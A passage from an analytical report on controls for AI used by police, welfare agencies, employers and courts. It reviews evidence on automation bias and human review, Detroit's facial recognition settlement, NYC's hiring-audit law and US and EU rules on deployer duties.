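Some people who run these tools think that deploying first is often right. They argue that controls take time and money, that people suffer while an organisation waits, and that rules written before anyone has used a tool are likely to address the wrong problems. Sir Mark Rowley made this case for policing on 24 June 2026 in *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology*.

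Rowley, who leads the Metropolitan Police (the Met), said that criminals are adopting AI without having to obey procurement or data protection rules. The police already answer to human rights and data protection law and to at least five regulators and commissioners. He said "we will fail" if the police have to wait for legislation before every new use. Buying a system can already take 15 months: six to define requirements, three to talk to suppliers and six to run the competition. Reviews of domestic homicides keep finding that agencies failed to join up information they already held, which a better system might have connected in time. He also said that the Met learns through small pilots, and that fingerprints and body-worn cameras faced resistance too before they became indispensable. In *Met to announce ambitious plans to scale drones, LFR and AI*, the Met proposes consistent principles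 with strong oversight and transparency, instead of a new legal framework for each technology.

The benefits he claimed are substantial. Video analysis software saved 454 officer days across 23 major investigations, or about 20 days each. Live facial recognition has contributed to more than 2,000 arrests since the start of 2024. At that rate, a 15-month delay would have meant about 1,000 fewer arrests if police would never have found those people otherwise. They would surely have found some of them, so the real number is lower, but not zero. His claim that a facial recognition alert is nearly three times as likely to lead to an arrest as a stop and search is weaker evidence. The cameras look for people on a list, many of whom the police already want to arrest, so even a fairly mediocre system would achieve this.

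In Liberty's reply, Cardoso agreed that it would be impractical for Parliament to pass a new law for every tool, and asked instead for one framework that can adapt, rules on what police may buy, and a regulator with real powers. PROBabLE Futures likewise warns that a law built on a closed list of technologies would soon need revision, and prefers one based on principles. The remaining disagreement is about what police should do until such a law exists. On the day of the speech, Liberty (2026) called on the Met to pause its use of powerful new surveillance tools, while Rowley announced that fixed cameras would become mainstream in central London.

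Liberty argues for a pause because police have not kept their own promises. Every chief constable in England and Wales signed a covenant in 2023 to use AI transparently and responsibly, and Cardoso says the public is still waiting for them to honour it. Several rape convictions are under review because a Derbyshire detective allegedly gave a chatbot biased prompts while preparing evidence. Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion* describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury over a burglary he had no part in. Facial recognition matched him using a photograph that Thames Valley Police had kept since 2021, when officers detained but never charged him. Rowley said the Met does not use such photographs for live facial recognition.

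The law may also do less to slow police down than Rowley suggested. In its consultation, the Home Office said that the existing rules did not give police the confidence to use facial recognition at much greater scale. If that is right, a clear statute could speed up deployment. A full pause would still mean fewer arrests in the meantime, which Liberty's statement does not account for.

Most of Rowley's argument is about waiting for Parliament, which the five controls do not require. A force can write a use policy, train its officers and name someone who can stop a tool while legislation is still years away. The Met did much of this in its 2024 facial recognition policy. Urgency is therefore a much stronger argument against waiting for new statutes than against controls that a force can introduce in a few weeks.

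The argument that good rules need experience is the hardest to dismiss. Amsterdam discovered only in its live pilot that the bias in its model had reversed, which drafting rules beforehand would not have predicted. Some of the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed regretted a contract's terms only after a tool had caused harm, when the terms were already fixed. But an organisation learns from a pilot only what it chooses to measure. HMRC drew the wrong lesson from its child benefit pilot because it was counting ineligible claims. Rowley's speech gave figures for arrests, officer days and public support, but none for people whom officers had stopped by mistake.

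## Experiments and field studies on training and human review

Laws and policies on AI prescribe training and human review more often than any other control. Human review means that a person checks a tool's output before anyone acts on it. In the earlier welfare example, the number of wrongful suspensions depended on how many wrong flags the caseworkers cleared, but the clearance rates were assumptions. Experiments and field studies give some idea of how well reviewers perform and whether training helps them.

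### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it in a review of earlier work. People may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or act on a wrong flag despite contradictory evidence. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, where people who have seen a tool make mistakes ignore it even when it is right.

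The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

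Doctors can also give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI did better than 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they discounted its advice too heavily.

A reviewer therefore has to tell right flags from wrong ones, and clearing many flags doesn't prove they can. If the welfare agency's caseworkers cleared 30% of flags at random, they would spare 1,485 honest claimants but also let 240 false claims through, and the share of correct suspensions would stay at 14%. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice had been correct in about two-thirds of those rejections. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people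 followed it when it was right, but did not detectably help them reject it when it was wrong.

### Hiring and lending

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to choose job applicants for interview. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three applicants. Four of the five were qualified, and other volunteers had rated their work histories as about equally strong. Two of these four were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, a simulated AI recommended the two groups evenly or favoured one.

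Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated share of choices with a white majority.

| What the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one other applicant | 49% | 54% |
| White applicants more often | 75% | 70% |
| Only white applicants | 90% | 85% |
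| Other applicants more often | 25% | 23% |
| Only other applicants | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, the researchers found no significant difference between its recommendations and people's choices. Hiring experience did not protect participants from the AI's influence. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45% less likely to favour white applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants.

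The design made it easy to defer to the AI because the four qualified applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following its recommendation among them. Some participants were also not paying much attention, and the researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified applicant. The experiment is better evidence about choices between similar applicants than about whether a recruiter would accept an obviously bad recommendation.

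Similar applicants are common in real hiring, however, and no reviewer could recognise this kind of bias from one vacancy. Even an unbiased AI that picked two of the four qualified applicants at random would recommend both white applicants for one job in six. A biased pattern would be clear after 50 vacancies, but only to someone monitoring the results across them.

In a larger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended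 on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers randomly assigned the professionals no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, although the researchers had warned those using the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men and also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, because the professionals overrode it to choose the kind of applicants they preferred.

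Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. But even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and on average they earned no more than people without AI. They followed the advice too rarely to gain from its accuracy but often enough to adopt its bias.

### Checking facial recognition matches

Police forces often defend facial recognition by saying that a trained person checks every match. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) is an important early test of such checks. The study used real Australian passport photographs and the kind of software that passport staff used to detect people applying under false names. For each photograph, the software returned the eight most similar faces from a large database. In half of the trials, one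 of the eight was an older picture of the same person. Participants had to pick out that picture or say that none of the eight matched.

Thirty-six students were right in 45% of trials with adult faces and 39% with children's. The researchers then tested 24 passport officers who checked such lists at work and had done passport work for eight years on average. The officers did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had much more training and spent a large part of each day comparing faces, scored about 20 percentage points higher.

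The software makes this task hard by selecting the faces that most resemble the photograph, so even the wrong candidates are good lookalikes. In an earlier study with line-ups of ten faces photographed on the same day, the error rate was 30%. The examiners' advantage is encouraging, but there were only seven of them, and the passport office had selected as well as trained them, so the result cannot show how much an ordinary officer would gain from the same training.

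*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that the average person makes errors on 20% to 30% of comparisons of unfamiliar faces. In the three experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants compared pairs of faces, some of which carried a label saying whether they matched. When the label was inconclusive, people recognised between 40% and 69% of the pairs that showed two different people. They generally did worse when the label was wrong, so a machine's error can make a reviewer less accurate than they would be without the machine.

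New York requires a trained investigator, a colleague and then a supervisor to look at each possible match, but all three compare the same two photographs, so a resemblance that misleads the first person will probably mislead the others. If each wrongly accepted a lookalike 30% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept fewer than 3% of lookalikes. The actual share is probably higher because their mistakes are probably related. In Trevis Williams's case, checking his height would have been more useful than having a third person look at his face.

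### What training achieves

In two randomised trials in Pakistan, doctors who had completed AI training diagnosed written cases within 75 minutes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial of erroneous advice, which ran from June to August 2025. Its 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each could consult ChatGPT's diagnoses for six cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the diagnoses for three of those cases.

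The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the flawed group lost about 28 points on each case with errors. According to the medical digest NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, though nobody required them to.

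Doctors in the trial lost 14 points despite 20 hours of training, but the trial cannot show whether training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same amount or more. The other trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same problem. Among the 58 doctors who completed it, those with access to a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those without. The paper takes this as evidence of a critical need for AI education, but both groups had the education, so the trial measured the value of the model. On its own, the model scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it.

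Few other studies measure what staff do after a course. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that evaluations of educator training mostly rely on self-report, knowledge tests and interviews. A deployer that counts certificates has even less evidence of what staff do than one that sets a test. Their study instead examined the chatbots that 87 educators built as the main assignment of an online course, collecting more than 17,000 messages.

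Narrow training looks more promising. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested a brief course in which experts taught analysts to recognise the visual faults in AI-generated images. Such courses often make people suspicious of every picture, so they catch more fakes but also reject more real photographs. This one improved the analysts' accuracy on real images. The task suited training unusually well because every image had a known right answer and the experts knew which faults to point out. A course for caseworkers on checking a fraud score would need examples of flags that had proved wrong, which an agency won't have if it never follows up its flags.

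Bias training may also have some effect. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, participants who took an implicit association test before choosing applicants, rather than after, chose people who did not fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often. The test measures how quickly someone links groups of people with ideas such as high status, and employers use similar tests in diversity training. None of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant, so the effect is uncertain.

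### Judging before seeing the advice

Employers can also require staff to form their own view before they see the tool's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 adapted for diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first. Others wrote down their own answer, then received the AI's opinion and a comparison of the two. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group did significantly better than the second, by 8.9 points.

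That result is weaker evidence against independent judgement than it seems. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors, so people who relied on it would naturally do well. In the transcripts, the doctor's answer also appeared to influence the AI, even though the AI had been instructed to analyse each case before considering that answer.

Whether people see an AI's advice before or after forming their own view matters more when the advice is wrong. In August 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to family doctors, who judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university, experienced doctors mostly held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it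 more. But people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view, including doctors, deferred more strongly.

For the public, explanations from the AI raised accuracy by about 13% when it was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, and a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the explanations help on average only if

13a > 21(1 − a)

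which means that the AI must be right more than about 62% of the time. Most good diagnostic tools would pass that test. A tool whose flags are mostly wrong, like the one in the welfare example, would fail it badly if a persuasive explanation had the same effect on caseworkers.

Another approach is for the AI to give no answer when its confidence is low. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025), this partly protected clinicians' treatment decisions from inaccurate advice, but clinicians also missed more diagnoses than they did without AI, perhaps because they took a missing answer to mean that nothing was wrong. Clinicians who had used AI before did not show this effect, so a short explanation of what a missing answer means might be useful training.

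### Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors at work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarised hundreds of pieces of administrative data as a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

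The county later discovered a fault that made some database queries wrongly return zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown on screen. Workers' decisions had changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

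This field study involved real families, which makes it more relevant than laboratory results. However, most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so workers saw few large errors. The faults were also not randomly assigned. The researchers defined a wrong score as one that differed from what the model should have produced, which is not the same as a wrong decision about a child.

Workers had information that the score did not include, especially what the caller had just told them. If a caller described a child in danger and the score was low, the worker had a reason to doubt the score. A person comparing two photographs or choosing between four similar CVs has no such second source of information.

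### Judges and risk scores

In Virginia, judges sentencing people for certain non-violent crimes receive a score that estimates the risk of reoffending, which the judges can ignore. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter sentences for people with low ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

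Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk largely because of their age. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people are less to blame. The tool measured only risk, but the judges also considered blame, so their leniency was not a failure to understand the score. Whether their overrides count as errors depends on the tool's purpose, which only a use policy can settle.

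In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2023) report a randomised trial on bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received a risk assessment in some cases, chosen at random. The assessments made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did after release. Members of the same team later found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

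The trial is the cleanest test of a tool in a real court, but it covers only one county. Elsewhere, judges have differed widely in how closely they follow risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which these differences widened the gaps between rich and poor defendants, and between Black and white ones. One study found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Letting judges override a tool can therefore bring back the biases it was meant to reduce.

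### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, some require that a person have the final say, and the strictest require "meaningful" human review. He argues that all three approaches fail in the same way.

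1. The policies assume that people can spot a tool's mistakes and correct them.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The requirement therefore makes a flawed tool look safe, and agencies adopt it without asking whether they should use it at all.
4. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result.

Several of the earlier cases fit the third and fourth steps. At HMRC, staff made every decision to suspend child benefit, as a rule against solely automated decisions would require, but about 14,400 eligible families still lost their payments. Workday's defence that recruiters make the decisions is weak for the same reason if those recruiters behave like the people in the hiring experiment.

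Green would still allow algorithms and human review, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why a tool suits the decision and to provide evidence that its form of review works. The public would have to approve the justification before the agency could use the tool.

The main evidence against the second step comes from Allegheny County, where reviewers caught errors that a fully automated system would have acted on. Michigan's unemployment agency, which made many fraud findings without human review, shows the risk of leaving it out. But neither example shows that any human review is enough, because so much depends on what reviewers know and can do. An article in The Parliament Magazine accepts that review sometimes works and argues that the EU should require tests of it. Green and his critics could agree on that, since both would need evidence about the particular tool and staff.

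A weakness of his proposal is that public approval can become a formality, just as review can. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, which advised the city to stop, but the city carried on. Rejecting a tool also leaves the decision to unaided people, who were biased too in Amsterdam's tests.

### Conditions for useful review

The studies suggest that review depends on time, independent information, authority and feedback. No experiment has tested all four together, and the support for each is uneven.

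Participants in the hiring experiment had less than a minute for each CV, while the American doctors in the diagnosis trial spent more than ten minutes on each case. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues links time pressure and complicated tasks with relying too much on a machine. An agency that buys a tool to save time has a reason to make human review as short as possible.

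The evidence is strongest for the value of information that reviewers have independently of the tool. This explains the contrast between the hotline workers and the face matchers, and why experienced doctors, who bring their own knowledge to a case, resist wrong advice better than students do. The tool's explanations are a poor substitute because they come from the same source as the error.

A reviewer's authority to override a system depends on the organisation as well as the software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* shows that people will seek a supervisor's approval to depart from a score, at least in an organisation that allows it. In the Commission's interviews with 13 of its professionals, participants said that they represented their employer and would not challenge its guidelines, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic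 AI* (2026) adds that overriding must not harm a reviewer's career where the employer measures how many cases each person finishes. A caseworker who has to explain every flag they clear, but none they approve, will learn that approving is quicker.

Feedback is the condition that offices most often lack. Passport officers with years of experience were no better than students, and an officer who misses a false application rarely hears about it. Recruiters never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Feedback may not be enough by itself. The article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people used a poor algorithm for several rounds, were given an explanation of how it worked, and still did not learn to disregard it.

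### From the laboratory to the office

The exact percentages from these experiments should not be applied to a welfare office or a police force. The radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the later images, and the doctors in Pakistan received them in half of their cases. A real tool may be wrong more often or much less often. Paid volunteers choosing imaginary employees also have less at stake than a caseworker whose name is on the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on automation when they had to answer for their decisions, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem.

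Reviewing AI output is harder in offices in some ways. Experimenters give participants a single task and often remind them that the AI can be wrong, whereas office staff work through similar cases all day and have other duties waiting. Errors are also easier to miss when they occur in one case in a hundred than in every second case. White and colleagues included the right face in half of their lists to get reliable measurements, but it hardly ever appears in real fraud checks.

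*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight consists mostly of theory or controlled studies of artificial tasks, and is disconnected from what reviewers do at work. The few field studies are consistent with the laboratory finding that advice changes decisions. They suggest that the size of this effect varies with the setting, and that skilled people with their own information can resist some errors in the advice.

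An agency could measure this by mixing 100 flags it knows to be wrong into its caseworkers' normal queue, with a safeguard so that nobody loses a payment, and counting how many they clear. If they cleared 50, the 95% confidence interval for their clearance rate would be about 40% to 60%, which would rule out the 90% in the careful version of the welfare example. The test would also need flags known to be right, because caseworkers who cleared everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

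## What happened when rules on use were imposed

Few agencies run tests like that unless required to. In several places, a court, city council or government has imposed controls on tools that organisations were already using, and the records give some idea of whether behaviour changed afterwards. The clearest change was in Detroit, where police facial recognition searches fell by 91% in two years.

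### Detroit's wrongful arrests

Detroit police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The city's Board of Police Commissioners approved the first policy in 2019. It restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and required a supervisor to confirm each match. Officers could use a match as a lead but could not arrest someone based on a match alone.

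Police wrongly identified Robert Williams and Michael Oliver through the software in 2019, and Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. They arrested all three, who are Black. Officers investigating a 2018 theft from a Shinola shop showed six photographs, including Williams's, to an employee who had seen the thief only on security video, and the employee picked Williams. Oliver, unlike the suspect, had tattoos covering both arms. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for robbery and carjacking and held her for 11 hours. Her arrest came more than three years after the department adopted its rule against arrests based on a match alone.

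The rule failed because police could follow a match with a line-up and count them as two pieces of evidence. If the real culprit is not in the database, the software returns a lookalike, and a witness may then pick that person because of the same resemblance. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which the psychologist Gary Wells made this point.

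Suppose half of all leads point to the culprit, and witnesses pick the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 8% of the time, an identification raises the chance that police have the right person from 50% to 88%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, an identification raises the chance only to 60%.

### The settlement and its rules

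After Woodruff sued in August 2023, the police chief, James White, called the mistake "absolutely inexcusable", BridgeDetroit reported. He blamed human error, not the software, and said police would stop putting facial recognition photographs in line-ups. The department's policy, as revised that month, also required two commanders to approve in writing any arrest that followed a match. Settlement talks with Williams began in September, according to the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan, which represented him. The city paid him $300,000, ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports, and did not admit liability.

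The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) brought the agreement into force on 28 June 2024. Its main rules are these:

- An arrest needs additional independent and reliable evidence. A match combined with a line-up identification is not enough.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that independent evidence links the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.
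- The report on a match must describe anything that makes the image unreliable, such as poor light. It must also give the number and dates of any other photographs of the same person in the database. If the software picked out one old photograph of a man and passed over three recent ones, a detective has a reason to doubt it.
- Detectives must have training in how the software works and where it fails, including its lower accuracy on darker skin.
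- Any breach is major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal.

For four years, the city may not weaken these protections, and either side can ask the judge to enforce them. The agreement is weakest on correcting past mistakes. If the department finds that a past arrest had no independent evidence behind it, it is required to tell the prosecutor but not the person it arrested.

The NYPD's rule that officers must corroborate a match, by comparison, does not say whether a line-up identification is enough.

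### Nine searches in a year

The 2020 figures come from BridgeDetroit, and the 2021 total comes from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) gives figures for 2023 and 2024, and its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) covers almost all of 2025. The last row comes from the 2026 report of the same name.

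| Period | Searches | Possible matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 |
| 2021 | 136 | Not reported |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025, to 28 December | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to 5 April | 1 | 1 |

The department credits its stricter rules for the fall in searches. The court order can explain only part of the fall, because the order came halfway through 2024. Even if police made all 27 of that year's searches before it, they were searching at a rate of 54 a year, about half the 2023 figure. Much of the drop must have followed the August 2023 changes, which the department made under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity.

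The department has not paid a facial recognition vendor since 2022, but it can ask the Michigan State Police to run searches on its behalf. The department says its reports include those searches. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count of the searches, they quoted a price of $1,000, and BridgeDetroit narrowed its request.

### Did Detroit lose errors, leads or both?

All three known wrongful arrests date from before the August 2023 changes, but this is weak evidence that each search has become safer. The 353 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023 led to one known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, the 37 searches since the start of 2024 would have led to about 0.1 wrongful arrests, so none would be expected even if the rules had not changed how police handle a match. Making far fewer searches does expose fewer people to mistakes.

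White said in August 2023 that the technology had helped police identify and arrest 16 murder suspects that year. If he was right, and police would not have found those people otherwise, going from 40 possible matches in 2023 to one is a serious loss. But the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction, so his figure is hard to check. Not every possible match is a useful lead either, since the 40 presumably include Woodruff's.

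The share of searches that produced a possible match also fell, from 39% in 2023 to 11% in 2025. There were only nine searches in 2025, and if the underlying rate were still 39%, chance alone would give a result that low about 8% of the time. Examiners may have become stricter, or detectives may now save the tool for difficult cases with poor pictures. Detroit probably avoided some errors and lost some useful leads, but nobody has measured how many of each.

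The settlement gave the department's civil rights division 180 days to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a match, and to record whether independent evidence supported it. The audit would show how often police relied on a match, or on a match and a line-up. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary. The department does not appear to have published the findings, and the settlement does not oblige it to.

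### Warnings that officers ignored

Many American police departments have a rule like Detroit's from 2019. The ACLU of Maryland wrote to the state's police that in most known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, officers made the arrest despite a warning that a match was not enough.

The Washington Post's 2025 investigation suggests that the problem is common. Its reporters identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 lacked the detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Because the reporters could not establish what the other 52 departments did, the share among all 75 could be anywhere from 20% to 89%.

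US police already need probable cause for an arrest, so some of these arrests were probably unlawful regardless of department policy. An officer can easily overlook a notice on a report that only repeats this legal duty. Detroit's newer rules are harder to overlook because they specify which evidence does not count and require two commanders to sign off before a match leads to an arrest.

### New Orleans

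A New Orleans law allowed police limited use of facial recognition in investigations but banned its use as a "surveillance tool". For two years, officers secretly received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private organisation whose network has about 5,000 cameras, some with built-in facial recognition. The system played a role in dozens of arrests, and police did not tell the people they arrested that it had been used. The Washington Post revealed this in 2025, and the department was supposed to have paused the arrangement that spring.

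*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes live facial recognition. He relies on police emails that a privacy researcher, Matthew Wollenweber, obtained through records requests. In one email, the head of Project NOLA told a detective that he had reactivated her account. The evidence stops in November, so Stanley is inferring that use continued into 2026.

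Wollenweber says the department never ordered officers to stop. It dismissed his complaints about the officers who had sent photographs, saying that asking Project NOLA to run a search was not a "use" of facial recognition. Unlike most of the police tools described so far, this one was apparently unlawful as well as ungoverned, but the police decided what the law covered. Officers also worked through personal phones and a private body not covered by public-records law, so there was no official log to check their account against. Wollenweber also says there was no process for deciding who went on the watchlist.

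### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The law does not require a tool to pass the audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices, and found reports from 18 and notices from 13.

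The small number does not prove that most of the other employers broke the law. According to FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole or most significant criterion in a decision, or can override a human decision. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 500 ranked applications, as in the earlier example, the employer could still say that the recruiter's judgement was the most significant criterion.

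An employer with no posted audit may have no tool covered by the law, may believe its tool isn't covered, or may be breaking the law. The study calls this "null compliance". If only 5% of the 391 employers had a covered tool, about 20 should have posted an audit, and the 18 that did would mean about 90% compliance. If half had one, compliance would be about 9%. Employers also have a reason to read the definition narrowly, because publishing an audit attracts attention and staying silent rarely has consequences.

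The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors examined the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The definition leaves room to contest these findings.

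The city had trouble identifying non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It could most easily check the employers that had disclosed it. Complaints could not make up for this, because applicants often do not know that an employer has used a tool. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, from one of the organisations behind the 391-employer study, says that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements.

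### US federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies a year to put minimum controls on their riskiest AI or stop using it. Its memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies the controls to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to services. AI used to identify criminal suspects, forecast crime or detect benefit fraud is presumed to be high-impact.

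| Minimum practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the tool before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and likely effects, get a review from someone who did not develop the tool, and have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep checking for poor performance and harm, including after the system or its setting changes |
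| Training | Train operators periodically on the particular tool |
| Human oversight | Make sure people can intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

Agencies can avoid the memo's requirements in several ways. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and that officer can waive a requirement for a particular tool by giving written reasons. The memo does not cover national security systems. Most importantly, an agency can conclude that a tool's output is not a "principal basis" for a decision, a phrase that leaves about as much room for judgement as New York's "most significant criterion".

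When the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Some had changed how they used AI. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development.

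Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact, as the Department of Energy did with two Copilot tools and the Environmental Protection Agency did with a records system. These changes may be correct, since a general office assistant is not usually the principal basis for a decision about anyone, but no one outside the agency has to approve them. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses.

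Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an updated inventory and did not reply to FedScoop. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person and check the face against a database. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the delay.

NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete.

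### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American memo because it also binds private companies. Tools that rank job applicants, assess eligibility for welfare or identify faces in police records are generally high-risk. Besides the trained oversight, monitoring and power to suspend described at the start, Article 26 requires deployers to:

- follow the provider's instructions, and use relevant and representative input data where they control the data
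- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities
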